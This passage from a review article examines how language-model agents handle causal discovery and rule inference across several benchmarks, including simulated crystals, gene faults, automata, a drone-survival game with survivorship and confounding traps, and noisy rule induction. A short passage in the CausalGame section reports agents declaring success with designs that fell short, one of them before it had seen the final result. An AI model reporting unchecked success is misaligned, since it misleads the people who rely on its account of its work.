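In the quadratic version, each cause contributes a squared term as well as a linear one, so a frequency with three causes has seven unknown numbers instead of four. GPT-5 mini still found most of the causal links but often got the numbers wrong, so it couldn't predict accurately.

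In the disturbance versions, the software draws a new hidden value after each intervention and uses it to shift some of the variables. A disturbance that shifts two or more variables is a hidden confounder. Disturbances are also a form of self-interference, because a variable may move only because the agent acted. The agent could detect a disturbance by making the same change twice and seeing different results.

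When the disturbance was not aimed at frequency, predictions stayed about as accurate as usual but the graphs got worse. This makes sense, because the frequency equation still held in every reading while the other properties changed for no visible reason. Predictions got worse when the disturbance could shift frequency. Yang and colleagues conclude that some of the earlier successes came from fitting one local equation rather than finding a robust mechanism. But noise in the frequency readings would make the equation harder for any learner to estimate. One would need the score of a good statistical method on the same readings to tell how much of the drop was avoidable.

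Letting frequency affect other properties made predictions easier, because frequency then had fewer causes, but made the full graph harder to recover.

For the last row, the researchers gave the agent a sequence of interventions chosen to leave few possible graphs. Correct predictions rose from 48 to 90 percent, and from 24 to 44 percent on six variables, while edge F1 fell slightly in both cases. Yang and colleagues infer that an agent recovers the graph better when it chooses its own experiments. That would match the nexiom experiment, where people who chose their tests drew better conclusions than people who watched. But the falls in F1 are small for a sample of 50 graphs, and the agent's written equations were again worse than its answers. An agent that gets its evidence all at once may also have fewer steps in which to revise what it has written. In a fairer comparison, the agent would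 write a new hypothesis after each kind of evidence.

### Committing before checking

GPT-5 mini left about half of its interventions unused, whether it succeeded or failed. With four variables, half the budget is six interventions, which is twice as many as a careful experimenter needs. A larger budget improved results only modestly, so a shortage of experiments was probably not the main problem.

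*A scalable environment for interactive causal discovery* reports that the final hypothesis matched the data the agent had collected 90.8 percent of the time in successful runs and 45.6 percent in failed ones. Suppose an agent records a frequency of 110 at a temperature of 20, then settles on frequency = 50 + 2 × temperature. The equation gives 90 at that temperature. This is a clear case of premature commitment, because the agent could have rejected the equation by checking it against the data it already had.

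Yang and colleagues added one step in which the agent checked its final hypothesis against everything it had seen. Correct predictions rose from 48 to 60 percent. If both figures come from the 50 four-variable graphs, the number of correct answers rose from 24 to 30, a difference that could be due to chance.

If a false hypothesis fits all the data, checking it against the data won't reveal the error. The researchers estimate that GPT-5.2-high's interventions on four-variable graphs left 3.6 graphs possible on average. This probably overstates the ambiguity, because their measure counts the graphs in an equivalence class without taking the exact linear equations into account. By the same measure, about 1.5 graphs remained possible with three variables, yet GPT-5.2-high gave the right graph every time.

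### Curing a fault without finding it

An agent may need to know even less about the mechanism to reach a goal than to make a correct prediction. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simulated organisms with 20 genes, three external signals and three visible traits. Each diseased organism had one hidden fault, either a gene stuck at high or low activity or a signal that was always on. The agent could raise, lower or block genes, activate signals, and watch the traits. It had to name the fault and then propose a treatment.

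Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, cured all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but named the right fault in only 11. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also cured all 20 and named the right fault in seven. The other five models cured more organisms than they diagnosed, too. If gene A is stuck on and overactivates gene B, which distorts a trait, an agent that wrongly blames B can still cure the organism by blocking B.

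The researchers could simulate every possible fault, so they could check whether the permitted experiments were enough to identify the true one. In 53 of 60 organisms, the experiments could distinguish the true fault from every alternative that fit the initial symptoms. Where an experiment could rule out at least one such alternative, the agent ran an experiment whose result favored the true fault over an alternative in 91 percent of sessions, but it named the right fault in only 30 percent of those sessions.

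These figures alone don't prove that the agents ignored decisive evidence. The researchers knew how the genes were connected, while the agents had to infer it. An experiment that rules out one alternative may also leave others possible.

In a more informative follow-up test, the researchers gave seven models the same 43 experimental records, nearly all from Opus 4.6, and varied how much help came with the records.

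| Help given with the record | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Two possible faults, and what each predicts for every experiment | 88–100% |
| Two possible faults | 51–74% |
| None | 37–77% |

The best reader diagnosed 77 percent of the organisms without help, so most of the records contained enough evidence. The models could find and interpret a result that distinguished between the possible faults once they had predictions of what each fault would produce. They had more trouble making those predictions, which requires some knowledge of how the genes are connected.

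Agents that had both raised and lowered the true cause diagnosed it correctly in 71 percent of sessions, compared with 4 percent for those that had changed it in only one direction. Testing a gene in both directions may make it easier to recognize as the cause, but an agent that already suspects a gene is also more likely to test it thoroughly.

### False laws that fit and true laws that don't

A false law can predict well if the test doesn't distinguish it from the true one. Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, gave a Claude Code agent measurements from simulated worlds with altered physical laws. In one world, drag increased with speed to the power of 1.6 instead of 1. The agent's law predicted new motion accurately enough to pass in all five trials, but it had the right form in only one. In another trial, the agent estimated an exponent of about 1.54 but chose 1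 because that law was simpler.

The opposite happened with an altered law of gravity, in which the force fell with distance to the power of 2.3 instead of 2. The agent recovered this law in four of five trials but predicted the orbits well enough in only one. Chauhan suggests that small errors in the coefficients built up over many orbits. For example, if the orbital period is wrong by 1 percent, the planet's predicted position is off by a quarter of an orbit after 25 orbits. The study had graded only 22 of its 60 planned trials, so it shows that both mismatches occur but not how common they are.

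*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) gives two examples from GPT-5.5 of a mismatch between how well a law fit the data and how much of the mechanism it captured. The model's law for the Keeling curve, a long record of atmospheric carbon dioxide, fit better than the reference law but captured only the trend. In a problem about how much a material bends light of different wavelengths, the model recovered the full hidden law, but its fit was worse than the reference law's.

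### Running the stated model on new interventions

A more demanding test runs the stated mechanism under interventions that were not in the data. *ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) gave language models tables of on-off variables recorded under various interventions. The models write a logical formula for each variable that has causes, such as "Y is on when X is off". A program then runs the formulas under the original interventions and under new ones. The models answer once, without tools or experiments of their own, so the test measures how well they infer rules from supplied data, but not how well they choose experiments.

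The table gives results for problems that don't reveal the causal order of the variables. The language models date from early 2026.

| System | Fits all the given data | Also right under every new intervention |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 12% |
| Statistical search for causes, then formulas | 99.6% | 62% |
| Direct search for formulas | 90% | 54% |

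GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 0.89 for direct causes, but it got the complete set of causes right in only 28 percent of problems. Small errors on individual variables add up over a whole problem. The model found exactly the right causes for a given variable 74 percent of the time. If a problem had four such variables and the errors were independent, it would get all four right only about 30 percent of the time.

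Even the search programs often failed under new interventions after fitting all the given data, which suggests that the data left several models possible. Batzoglou therefore added data that ruled out every rival model the language models or search programs had found. With the added data, every language-model answer that fit all the given data was also right under every new intervention. This is partly by design, because the added data targeted such rivals, but it shows that a good fit is strong evidence of the mechanism when the data have ruled out the alternatives. Success on a few new cases is weaker evidence. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) reports good predictions from agent-written models but cautions that its limited tests do not establish causal identification.

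The language models did much better when Batzoglou gave them a working model and asked them to write a different one that fit the same data, then propose an experiment to tell the two apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 95 percent of problems, but it had solved only 11 percent of them when it had to find a model from scratch. Like the gene experiments, this suggests that language models can compare explicit hypotheses much better than they can construct them.

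### Recovering the whole machine

Early agents could recover only very small mechanisms. *Auto-Bench* (Chen, Anumasa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could find a hidden network of molecules in which changing one molecule altered everything downstream. An agent could propose a new network after each experiment and didn't have to distinguish direct links from indirect ones. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, solved every three-molecule network but only 3 of 20 networks with ten molecules.

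*Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?* (Menaged, Lior and colleagues, 2026) required agents to recover a hidden finite automaton exactly. A finite automaton reads a word letter by letter, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the word. An agent can ask whether the hidden automaton accepts a particular word, or propose a complete automaton. If the proposal is wrong, the agent gets a word that one automaton accepts and the other rejects.

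One hidden machine accepts every word of a's and b's that contains at least one b. An agent that concludes the machine accepts every word is wrong only about words with no b, so it would correctly classify 2,036 of the 2,047 words with up to ten letters (counting the empty word), or 99.5 percent. Random test words would seldom reveal the mistake, but proposing the rule would reveal it at once, because a wrong proposal returns a counterexample. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved this machine in three proposals. It first proposed that the machine rejects everything, then that it accepts everything, and it found the true rule after the counterexample "aaa".

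The project page for *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of six models, solved 85 percent of machines with four or five states, but no model solved more than 25 percent of those with eight or nine. Two standard algorithms solved all of the larger machines. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved none of the machines when given the number of queries that the more efficient algorithm needed, and 55 percent when given twice as many.

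To find out why agents failed, Menaged and colleagues ran three other algorithms on the answers each agent had collected. If any algorithm found the hidden machine, the agent had enough evidence but failed to use it. If none did, the researchers attributed the failure to the agent's choice of queries. Every model failed in both ways, and the weaker ones failed mostly because they chose poor queries.

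The agents also lost track of what they knew. After about 60 steps, even DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the most consistent model, wasted about 20 percent of its queries by repeating earlier questions or proposing machines that its evidence had already ruled out, the same mistake that GPT-5 mini made with the crystals. But the agents had only the two kinds of query and couldn't run code, so they had to keep track of everything in text. An agent that could run code could write one of the standard algorithms and use it to choose the queries.

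## Can agents see through biased samples and hidden common causes?

In most experiments so far, the evidence was incomplete but not selected to mislead. CausalGame (Chen et al., July 2026) usually gives the agent misleading records first, then lets it run its own tests. The leading agents often overcame the biased records in one family of games, but did worse in a second family that involves a hidden common cause. In both families, their explanations seldom received credit for naming the mechanism.

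### How the game works

The agent designs drones that must survive a flight through a hostile canyon. It sets the armor on each of seven parts (engine, wing, body, cockpit, antenna, camera and gun) from 0 to 50. In most scenarios it starts with an archive of past flights that includes only the drones that returned.

The agent can then test 200 drones in up to ten batches. After each batch, it learns how many survived, but it sees damage only on the survivors. Finally, it submits one design, and the software flies 1,000 drones of that design. The agent wins if at least 75 percent survive, or 55 percent in one scenario. The agent also writes a report, which three language models grade against a description of the true mechanism. CausalGame's *Documentation* lists 14 scenarios: six versions of an antenna trap, seven of a deployment-zone trap, and one with noisy weather readings.

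### The antenna trap

A working antenna emits a signal that helps the enemy find the drone. Storms break antennas, and a drone with a broken one is harder to detect.

Suppose 100 drones fly and storms break the antennas on 50 of them. Of those 50, 45 survive, compared with 15 of the 50 whose antennas still work. Three quarters of the 60 survivors have broken antennas, so the antenna looks like a weak spot that needs more armor. Inspecting the 40 lost drones would correct this impression, because 35 of them had working antennas, but the agent can't do that.

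In *Are frontier LLMs ready to be AI scientists?* (2026), MBZUAI, the university that led the research, compares this to a wartime problem. Analysts were tempted to reinforce bombers where the returning planes had bullet holes, until the statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that planes hit elsewhere had not come back. By Wald's reasoning, the agent could infer that a drone can survive without its antenna, but it would still need an experiment to learn that losing the antenna helps.

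The equations show which experiment. Let x be the antenna's armor and d the storm damage. The antenna starts with 50 points of health and ends with

H = max(0, 50 − d + min(3.5x, 0.8d)).

If the antenna still works, the chance of detection is b + 0.75 × H/50, where b is a base rate. If it is broken, the chance is 0.3b. For a storm that does 50 points of damage, with b = 0.1, this gives:

| Antenna armor | Health after the storm | Chance of detection |
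|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3% |
| 5 | 17.5 | 36% |
| 10 | 35 | 63% |
| 20 | 40 | 70% |
| 40 | 40 | 70% |

Armor absorbs at most 80 percent of the damage, so raising it above about 11 has no further effect in this storm. An agent that tries only values from 15 to 40 will see just chance variation, and may settle on whichever value happened to do best. It has to test values near zero to see armor's effect.

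Two runs on the project page differ in this way. In one, the agent suspected that the archive was biased and flew the archived design again. The archive showed 100 percent survival, but only 40 percent of the new batch survived. The agent then set the antenna's armor to 0, saw 85 percent survive, and won with 926 of 1,000 drones surviving. In the other run, which had a more misleading archive, the agent never set the armor below 20. Its best batch had 60 percent survival with the armor at 40, so it submitted that value, and 344 of 1,000 drones survived. Flying an old design again is an easy way to test for selection bias, and the agent doesn't need to know what caused the bias.

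Chen and colleagues also describe a run in which MiMo-V2-Flash started with a good design and abandoned it. The archived drones had antenna armor of 5, and a simple program that submitted the starting design unchanged won this scenario every time. The agent raised the armor to 15, and only 9 of 20 drones survived. It then decided that other parts needed more armor too, but this didn't help. It finally submitted a design with antenna armor of 10, and about 53 percent of the drones survived.

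### The deployment-zone trap

In the second family, each drone flies in one of five hidden zones. The zone determines both the drone's altitude, which the agent can see, and the level of electromagnetic interference, which it can't. The low-altitude zones have high interference, which cuts communications and causes losses. Altitude therefore predicts survival without affecting it, and an agent may waste its armor on the engine, trying to make the drones fly higher.

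This trap is modeled on William Farr's work on cholera in 1850s London. MBZUAI explains that Farr found lower death rates at higher elevations and concluded that altitude protected people, but contaminated water at lower elevations caused the difference.

The drones in these scenarios have an eighth part, a shield, and the agent also picks one of five add-on modules. Only the signal filter reduces interference. With shield armor s, and r = 0.55 for the filter or 0 for any other module, interference e falls to e × (1 − min(0.015s + r, 0.95)). The chance of failure is 1.5 times the amount by which the remaining interference exceeds 0.1. For e = 0.8:

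| Protection | Interference left | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 100% |
| Shield at 25 | 0.50 | 60% |
| Filter | 0.36 | 39% |
| Shield at 50 | 0.20 | 15% |
| Shield at 25 and filter | 0.06 | 0% |

An agent could find the best combination without learning that interference exists, because ten batches of 20 drones are enough to try all five modules at two shield levels. A program that set every part to 50 always won four of the six scenarios with constant conditions, with about 78 percent survival. The language models averaged between 60 and 71 percent in those six. Winning is therefore weak evidence that an agent has discovered a hidden common cause, though an agent that loses has missed a remedy that its ten batches were enough to find.

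### What the scores show

Chen and colleagues tested 30 models from 2025 and 2026, with three runs per scenario. They counted different reasoning settings of a model separately. Before the runs reported here, they found and fixed a leak of scenario information. The table shows average survival for several of the agents and groups the antenna and deployment scenarios.

| | Antenna (6) | Deployment (6) | Deployment with shift | Noisy weather | All 14 |
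|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed to win | 75% | 75% | 75% | 55% | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.0% | 69.9% | 31.2% | 27.3% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 80.8% | 67.8% | 32.6% | 24.3% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5.5, standard | 79.5% | 66.2% | 32.2% | 28.4% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high reasoning | 79.4% | 64.0% | 34.7% | 20.7% | 65.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 51.2% | 55.8% | 33.4% | 18.1% | 49.5% |
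| Average of all 30 | 72.0% | 63.2% | 32.7% | 25.3% | 62.1% |

The best agent scored 68.0 percent, well below the 78 to 85 percent that the researchers calculate for the best designs. Simple methods were not far behind. Submitting the starting design scored 49.0 percent, random armor 52.0 percent, and maximum armor everywhere 52.7 percent. Running ten random tests and having a language model interpret them scored 57.5 percent, which beat three of the 30 agents. More reasoning did not reliably help GPT-5.5, whose scores at three reasoning settings were too close to rank.

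The researchers conclude that no model shows reliable causal thinking, but the overall averages understate how well the leading agents did on the antenna trap. Opus 4.5 and all three GPT-5.5 settings averaged above the winning threshold on it. The calculated optimum is also not always an upper limit, since Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 92.6 percent on one version of the antenna trap.

Two scenarios lower every average because conditions change between the agent's tests and the final flight. In the deployment version with this shift, every model scored between about 31 and 35 percent, so the scenario can't be used to tell good agents from bad ones.

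The other is the weather scenario, the benchmark's main test of measurement error. Its readings have 20 percent noise in storms and 5 percent in clear weather. Storms also occur on 70 percent of test flights but only 30 percent of final flights, and the antenna setting that works in a storm fails in clear weather. With heavy armor on the antenna, the equations give about 70 percent survival in the tests and 30 percent in the final flight, plus a small bonus for the engine. An agent could correct for all the noise, choose the best design for the conditions it tested, and still lose. The models' average of 25.3 percent is therefore weak evidence of how they handle measurement error.

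Hidden confounding is also hard to isolate because every deployment scenario contains the hidden zone. Of the three flaws, only selection bias has a matched comparison.

Three runs per scenario are also few, given how much results vary. Qwen3.7 Max averaged 66.8 percent on the basic antenna trap, with a standard deviation of 28.6 points. Two runs near 83 percent and one near 34 percent would produce those numbers, so the average may not be close to any run's score.

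### How the agents went wrong

To see what agents did rather than what they wrote, Chen and colleagues examined the designs agents tested in 504 antenna sessions. (A figure caption gives the number of sessions as 62.) In 74.4 percent of the sessions, the agent tried no more than two values for at least one part, which the researchers count as too little exploration.

That measure would also count a well-designed experiment as a failure. To learn what the antenna does, an agent should vary the antenna's armor and hold the other six parts fixed. With only ten batches, it can't explore all seven parts thoroughly anyway. The measure would be more informative if it covered only the antenna.

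Two other patterns are clearer mistakes. In 12.5 percent of sessions, the agent lowered the antenna's armor but stopped between 6 and 10, above the best range of 5 or less. In 9.7 percent, it tested a value in the best range and then submitted 10 or more. In one session, for example, Opus 4.5 saw 70 percent survival with the armor at 5, then went back to 10.

Small batches may explain some of these reversals. If a design's true survival rate is 70 percent, the survival rate in a batch of 20 has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. If an agent flew this design in all ten batches, its best batch would show 85 percent survival on average. An agent that picks the highest scorer of ten different designs is partly picking the luckiest batch, and should expect a worse result in the final flight.

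Runs with correct causal reasoning suffered less from this problem. Among runs with 75 to 85 percent survival in testing, survival rose by 3.0 points on average in the final flight when the agent's report met all three standards for causal reasoning. In the other runs it fell by 4.5 points. No other graded quality, such as citing experimental data, made a similar difference.

Understanding the mechanism may well have helped, because it gives an agent a reason to trust a design besides its score in one batch. But agents that correctly explained the antenna trap had probably also tested armor near zero, where survival really is high, so their good batches would be less likely to result from luck, whether or not the explanation helped. Comparing agents that submitted the same design, with and without the right explanation, would help to separate the effect of the explanation from the effect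 of the design.

Some agents were also far too confident. In 39 sessions across the agents and the single-turn models described below, the model declared success with a design that clearly fell short. GLM-4.7 reported that its mission was complete before it had seen the final result of 50.1 percent.

### Were the explanations really so poor?

Causal reasoning is worth 11 of the 16 points for a report: five for identifying the true mechanism, four for pointing out the misleading correlation, and two for giving a testable chain of causes. On each of these three criteria, 87 to 92 percent of sessions scored zero and 5 to 7 percent got full credit.

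Winning agents did little better at causal reasoning. In the antenna scenarios, the runs with the lowest survival averaged 0.05 out of 1 for identifying the mechanism, and those with the highest averaged 0.42. In the deployment scenarios, only two runs reached the highest level of survival, and both scored zero for causal reasoning.

The grading may be too harsh, though. An agent given the published prompts learns that it should maximize survival, but not that a grader will look for an explicit account of the misleading correlation. The graders see only the agent's final reflection and a summary of its actions. An agent may therefore have used the mechanism without writing it down, as probably happened in Yang and colleagues' crystal laboratory.

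The three graders agreed only moderately on the causal reasoning criteria, with an intraclass correlation between 0.61 and 0.64 (1 is perfect agreement), compared with above 0.85 on the other criteria. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to the large number of zeros, which does lower the measure. A more serious problem is that, in one of their published examples, the grader gave zero for identifying the mechanism because, according to its comments, it had no description of the true one. Chen and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

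Their summary of the reports is also puzzling. They class 68.4 percent of agent sessions as "No Engagement", meaning the agent neither designed meaningful experiments nor identified a mechanism, yet 71 percent of sessions earned at least some credit for supporting their conclusions with experimental data. The low scores for causal reasoning probably reflect a real weakness, since agents' choices of design also show confusion, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

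### Do biased data lead to biased tests?

To measure the effect of selection bias, the researchers replaced the survivors-only archive with a balanced one, which raised the agents' survival by 8.7 points. The gain was 7.2 points when each model had a single turn to write one program that analyzed the data and submitted a design.

They suggest that agents are more sensitive because errors build up over many turns, as biased records lead the agent to choose biased tests, which produce more biased data. This would be a form of self-interference, since the agent misleads itself by choosing which cases to see.

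The game limits such a loop because each batch reveals how many drones were lost, which gives an unbiased estimate of survival for the tested design. The bias can persist if the agent misinterprets the damage on survivors or keeps testing designs in the wrong range, like the agent that never set the antenna's armor below 20. But one batch with the armor at 0 could break the loop.

The scenarios without an archive offer another comparison. The table shows average survival across all 30 models.

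| Archive | Antenna: agents | Antenna: single turn | Deployment: agents | Deployment: single turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors only | 67.2% | 70.2% | 60.4% | 60.6% |
| None | 71.3% | 69.8% | 64.3% | 62.2% |
| Balanced | 74.3% | 73.9% | 70.8% | 71.3% |

The whole difference between 8.7 and 7.2 comes from the antenna trap. In the deployment trap, a balanced archive helped single-turn models slightly more than agents. Excluding one model, Grok 4.20, shrinks the gap from 1.5 points to about 0.65. The variation between repeated runs implies a standard error of at least 1.2 points, so the original gap could easily be due to chance.

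The scenarios without an archive fit the researchers' idea better. Removing the biased archive raised survival by about 4 points for agents but only 0.6 for single-turn models. This gap is about 2.5 times its standard error, so a biased archive may well harm agents more. The table also shows that a good archive itself helps, since about half of the 8.7-point gain came from supplying useful records and the other half from removing misleading ones.

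Even so, greater harm doesn't show that there is a loop, because agents may just rely more on the archive when they choose their first test. The two setups also differ in other ways. Agents had to explain their reasoning before every action and run at least one test, while single-turn models had neither requirement and their program could call the simulator without limit.

Results on harder versions of the two traps are evidence against the loop. These versions make the archive more misleading by using Simpson's paradox, in which a trend across all the records reverses within subgroups. Agents averaged 65.8 percent on the harder versions, up from 63.8 percent on the basic ones, while single-turn models fell from 65.4 to 63.0 percent. If agents amplified bias, their scores should have fallen more than those of single-turn models.

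A direct experiment would give two copies of a model the same biased archive. One copy would choose its own tests, and the other would get the results of randomly chosen tests. If a model's choice of tests reinforces the archive's bias, the first copy should do worse than the second, and the gap should be smaller when both start with a balanced archive. Chen and colleagues have not run this experiment, and they warn that their comparison of agents with single-turn models is not controlled.

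### Better harnesses and later results

The agents' scores depend partly on ReAct, a simple harness in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Chen and colleagues also tried OpenCode, a coding harness that lets the model write and run its own analysis and keep files. OpenCode raised the average score of five models from 60.5 to 67.4 percent. GPT-5.2 gained 13.9 points, while Kimi K2.5 gained only 2.2.

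A more specialized harness did better still on the basic traps. In *CauProphet*, Wu and Lu (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro a harness that records causal hypotheses, compares alternatives and suggests observations that could distinguish them. The model won all three runs in each of two trap scenarios. In the original study, the same model with the simple harness averaged 69.0 percent on the basic antenna trap and 70.3 percent on the basic deployment trap, both below the winning threshold. Survival fell when Wu and Lu removed the parts of their harness that track hypotheses but kept the tools for causal calculations.

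Six wins are a small sample, and Wu and Lu were testing their own harness, but the result suggests that the original scores understate what at least one of the models could do. CausalGame's *Leaderboard* lists older scores for 29 of the same models, and there appear to be no published scores for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. The benchmark therefore shows that many agents from 2025 and the first half of 2026 fell for these traps, but not how often the strongest current agents would.

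## What does noise do to the rules that models infer?

CausalGame's weather scenario reveals little about how agents handle measurement error. In simpler tests, researchers give a model examples of a hidden rule, some of them wrong, and check which rule the model writes down.

Suppose a machine doubles any number, and a learner has five readings: 1 gives 2, 2 gives 4, 3 gives 6, 4 gives 9, and 5 gives 10. The 9 is a misreading, but the learner could fit it by concluding that the machine doubles every number and then adds one if the original number was a multiple of four. If the machine did follow that rule, the 9 would be correct, and a learner that dismissed it as noise would miss part of the rule.

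The five readings fit both explanations. A learner that can experiment should enter 4 again. If the machine gives 8, one of the two readings was wrong, and a third will help show which. If it gives 9 again, the learner can enter 8, which should give 17 if the exception is real. A learner with a fixed list of examples can't run these tests, so it has to weigh how common errors are against how odd the exception would be.

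### Wrong examples in the record

In *Patterns Over Principles*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models a fixed list of ten examples of each hidden rule and told them that some might be wrong. The model wrote the rule as a short program, which had to get all ten new examples right. The problems covered 250 ways of changing a list of numbers (such as sorting or reversing it), three letter-substitution ciphers, and addition in base 7, 8 or 9.

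The table shows the percentage of problems solved when the models had to write the program without reasoning first. The Caesar cipher shifts every letter by the same number of places, and the Atbash cipher reverses the alphabet.

| Wrong examples | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists, GPT-4o | 39.9 | 36.9 | 31.9 | 26.1 |
| Lists, DeepSeek-V3 | 43.1 | 40.8 | 35.3 | 30.5 |
| Caesar, GPT-4o | 68.3 | 75.3 | 75.3 | 64.7 |
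| Caesar, DeepSeek-V3 | 50.0 | 24.3 | 15.3 | 11.0 |
| Atbash, GPT-4o | 48.0 | 34.7 | 27.3 | 22.7 |
| Atbash, DeepSeek-V3 | 21.7 | 15.3 | 21.3 | 16.7 |

On the list problems, both 2024 models lost about a third of their accuracy when three of the ten examples were wrong. Some of that loss may come from having fewer correct examples, since the wrong ones replaced correct ones and left only seven. Giving the models only those seven would show how much harm the three wrong examples did.

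The cipher results are more erratic, and much of DeepSeek-V3's sharp drop on the Caesar cipher was due to the ban on reasoning. When the model was allowed to reason step by step, it solved 80.5 percent of the Caesar problems with one in ten examples wrong, only four percentage points fewer than with no wrong examples.

The errors in the ciphers and lists were random replacements, while the wrong examples in the arithmetic problems followed ordinary base-10 addition. In base 8, for instance, 25 + 36 is 63, but a wrong example would give 61. When one example in ten was wrong in this way, DeepSeek-V3's score on base 8 fell from 96 to 83 percent, and GPT-4o's from 22 to 8, even with step-by-step reasoning. Errors that fit a familiar rule may be harder to dismiss than random ones, though the study did not compare the two kinds on the same problems.

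### The same score on different problems

Noise can change which problems a model solves even when its accuracy stays level. For example, a model that tries ten problems with clean examples and then again with noisy ones might solve the same number both times, but not the same problems.

| Problem | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
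| Noisy | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |

The model solves six of the ten problems each time, so its accuracy doesn't change. But it no longer solves problems 5 and 6 and now solves 7 and 8, so its result is the same on only six of the ten. Li and colleagues call this share, here 60 percent, the consistency score.

DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, came close to this pattern on the Atbash cipher. It solved 65 of 100 problems with clean examples and 65 when one example in ten was wrong. With the noise, it failed 15 problems it had solved with clean examples and solved 15 it had failed, for a consistency score of 70 percent. On the 250 list problems, the noise mostly did harm, as the model lost 25 and gained only 6.

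Li and colleagues interpret low consistency as a sign that models match familiar patterns instead of working out a stable rule. The score can't establish that by itself, because a model may also give different answers when it attempts the same clean problem twice. If R1 had an independent 65 percent chance of solving each Atbash problem on each attempt, two attempts would both succeed or both fail about 55 percent of the time, even without noise. The score should therefore be compared with the consistency between two clean runs. A high score isn't always good either, because a model that fails every problem, with or without noise, also gets a perfect consistency score.

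### Drawing rules from random subsets

To reduce the harm from wrong examples, Li and colleagues had the model write several rules, each from a random subset of the examples, and one more from the full set. Ordinary code then ran every rule on all the examples and kept the rule that fit the most examples. They showed the model some examples that this rule got right and some that it got wrong, and had it revise the rule. The revision replaced the old rule only if it fit more examples.

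This works because some subsets contain no errors. Suppose one of the ten examples is wrong and each subset contains five examples. Half of all possible subsets are then error-free, and five random subsets will include at least one of these 97 percent of the time. A rule that the model derives from an error-free subset should fit nine of the ten examples, more than most false rules do.

When one example in ten was wrong, the method raised GPT-4o's score on the list problems from 40.4 percent with step-by-step reasoning to 57.2 percent, and DeepSeek-V3's from 52.0 to 64.8. On base-8 addition, GPT-4o reached 51 percent with the method and no more than 18 percent with any other. The best of the first set of rules already scored 40 percent, so most of that gain came before any revision. Using subsets of the examples may not explain the whole gain, because the method also checked each rule with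 code, while its main rival took a majority vote among several answers. Drawing every rule from the full set and checking those rules with code would separate the two effects.

The method is less likely to get an error-free subset as errors become more common. If three of the ten examples are wrong, only one subset in twelve is error-free, and five subsets include an error-free one only 35 percent of the time.

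It can also choose the wrong rule when the right one is on the list. In the doubling example, "double the number" fits four of the five readings, but "double it, and add one to multiples of four" fits all five and would be chosen. The revision step makes this worse because it favors any patch that covers the remaining failures. The method stops revising once a rule fits a preset share of the examples, which has the same trade-off as letting a game-playing harness accept a few mismatches. The right share depends on the error rate, which the learner may not know.

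The method also doesn't help if most of the errors follow the same wrong rule. For example, if six in ten sums used base 10, base 10 would fit best.

### Keys that sometimes fail

An agent that gathers its own evidence can retest a doubtful result. *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with 100 children aged 7 to 10 on a puzzle with five locked boxes and 13 keys. To open a box, the number on the key had to match the number of shapes on the box. But a teacher told the children that each key opens the box of the same color, and showed them a red key opening the red box, a pair that fit both rules. The children had to pick up a box to see all its shapes, and the right key didn't always work.

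Suppose the right key works 70 percent of the time and a wrong key never works. A failure is then much weaker evidence than a success. A learner who initially gives a key a 50 percent chance of being right should lower that to 23 percent after one failure and to 8 percent after two, but a single success proves that the key is right.

Sixty-six percent of the children opened all five boxes, but only 15 percent could then apply the number rule to new boxes. The rest had found keys that worked without learning why they worked.

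The researchers tested GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1, both from 2025, and DeepSeek V3.2 under up to three conditions. In the first, everything was visible and the keys always worked. In the second, everything was still visible but the keys were unreliable. In the third and hardest, the keys were unreliable and the shapes were hidden, but the model could ask to pick up a box. The model wrote its rule as a short program, and the harness chose which key to try. DeepSeek V3.2 never found the number rule, even when everything was visible, so the researchers did not test it in the third condition.

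In one run with hidden shapes and unreliable keys, GPT-5.2 handled a misleading result well. After matching by color and then by shape had failed, the model looked at all five boxes and proposed the number rule. The harness tried key 2 on the pink box, which was the correct match, but the lock didn't open. GPT-5.2 kept the rule. The next key opened the red box, but this was weak evidence for the number rule because the key also matched the box by color. The harness then tried key 2 on the pink box again, and it worked. GPT-5.2 was right to keep the rule after one failure, but it didn't choose the retry that supported the rule.

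The children also tended to retry keys that had just failed. Qin and colleagues fitted simple mathematical models of behavior to both groups. The model that best fit the children assumed that they discounted failures and made up new rules as they went. When the keys were reliable, a version that assumed every failure was taken at face value fit the language models better. As the evidence became less reliable and less complete, the language models moved toward the children's pattern.

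The language models followed the teacher more closely than the children did. They always began with the color rule, while 21 of the 100 children tried something else first. Some models kept using the color rule to the end. One final program from GPT-5.2 matched keys by number if they had one and by color otherwise, which was enough to open every box.

They also looked more systematically. They tried a few keys, then began picking up boxes, whereas 30 children never examined any box. Examining all five was reasonable, since the number rule can't be applied to a box until its shapes have been counted. In another run, GPT-5.2 skipped some boxes and ended with a rule that used numbers for the boxes it had examined and colors for the others.

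### Do agents repeat doubtful measurements?

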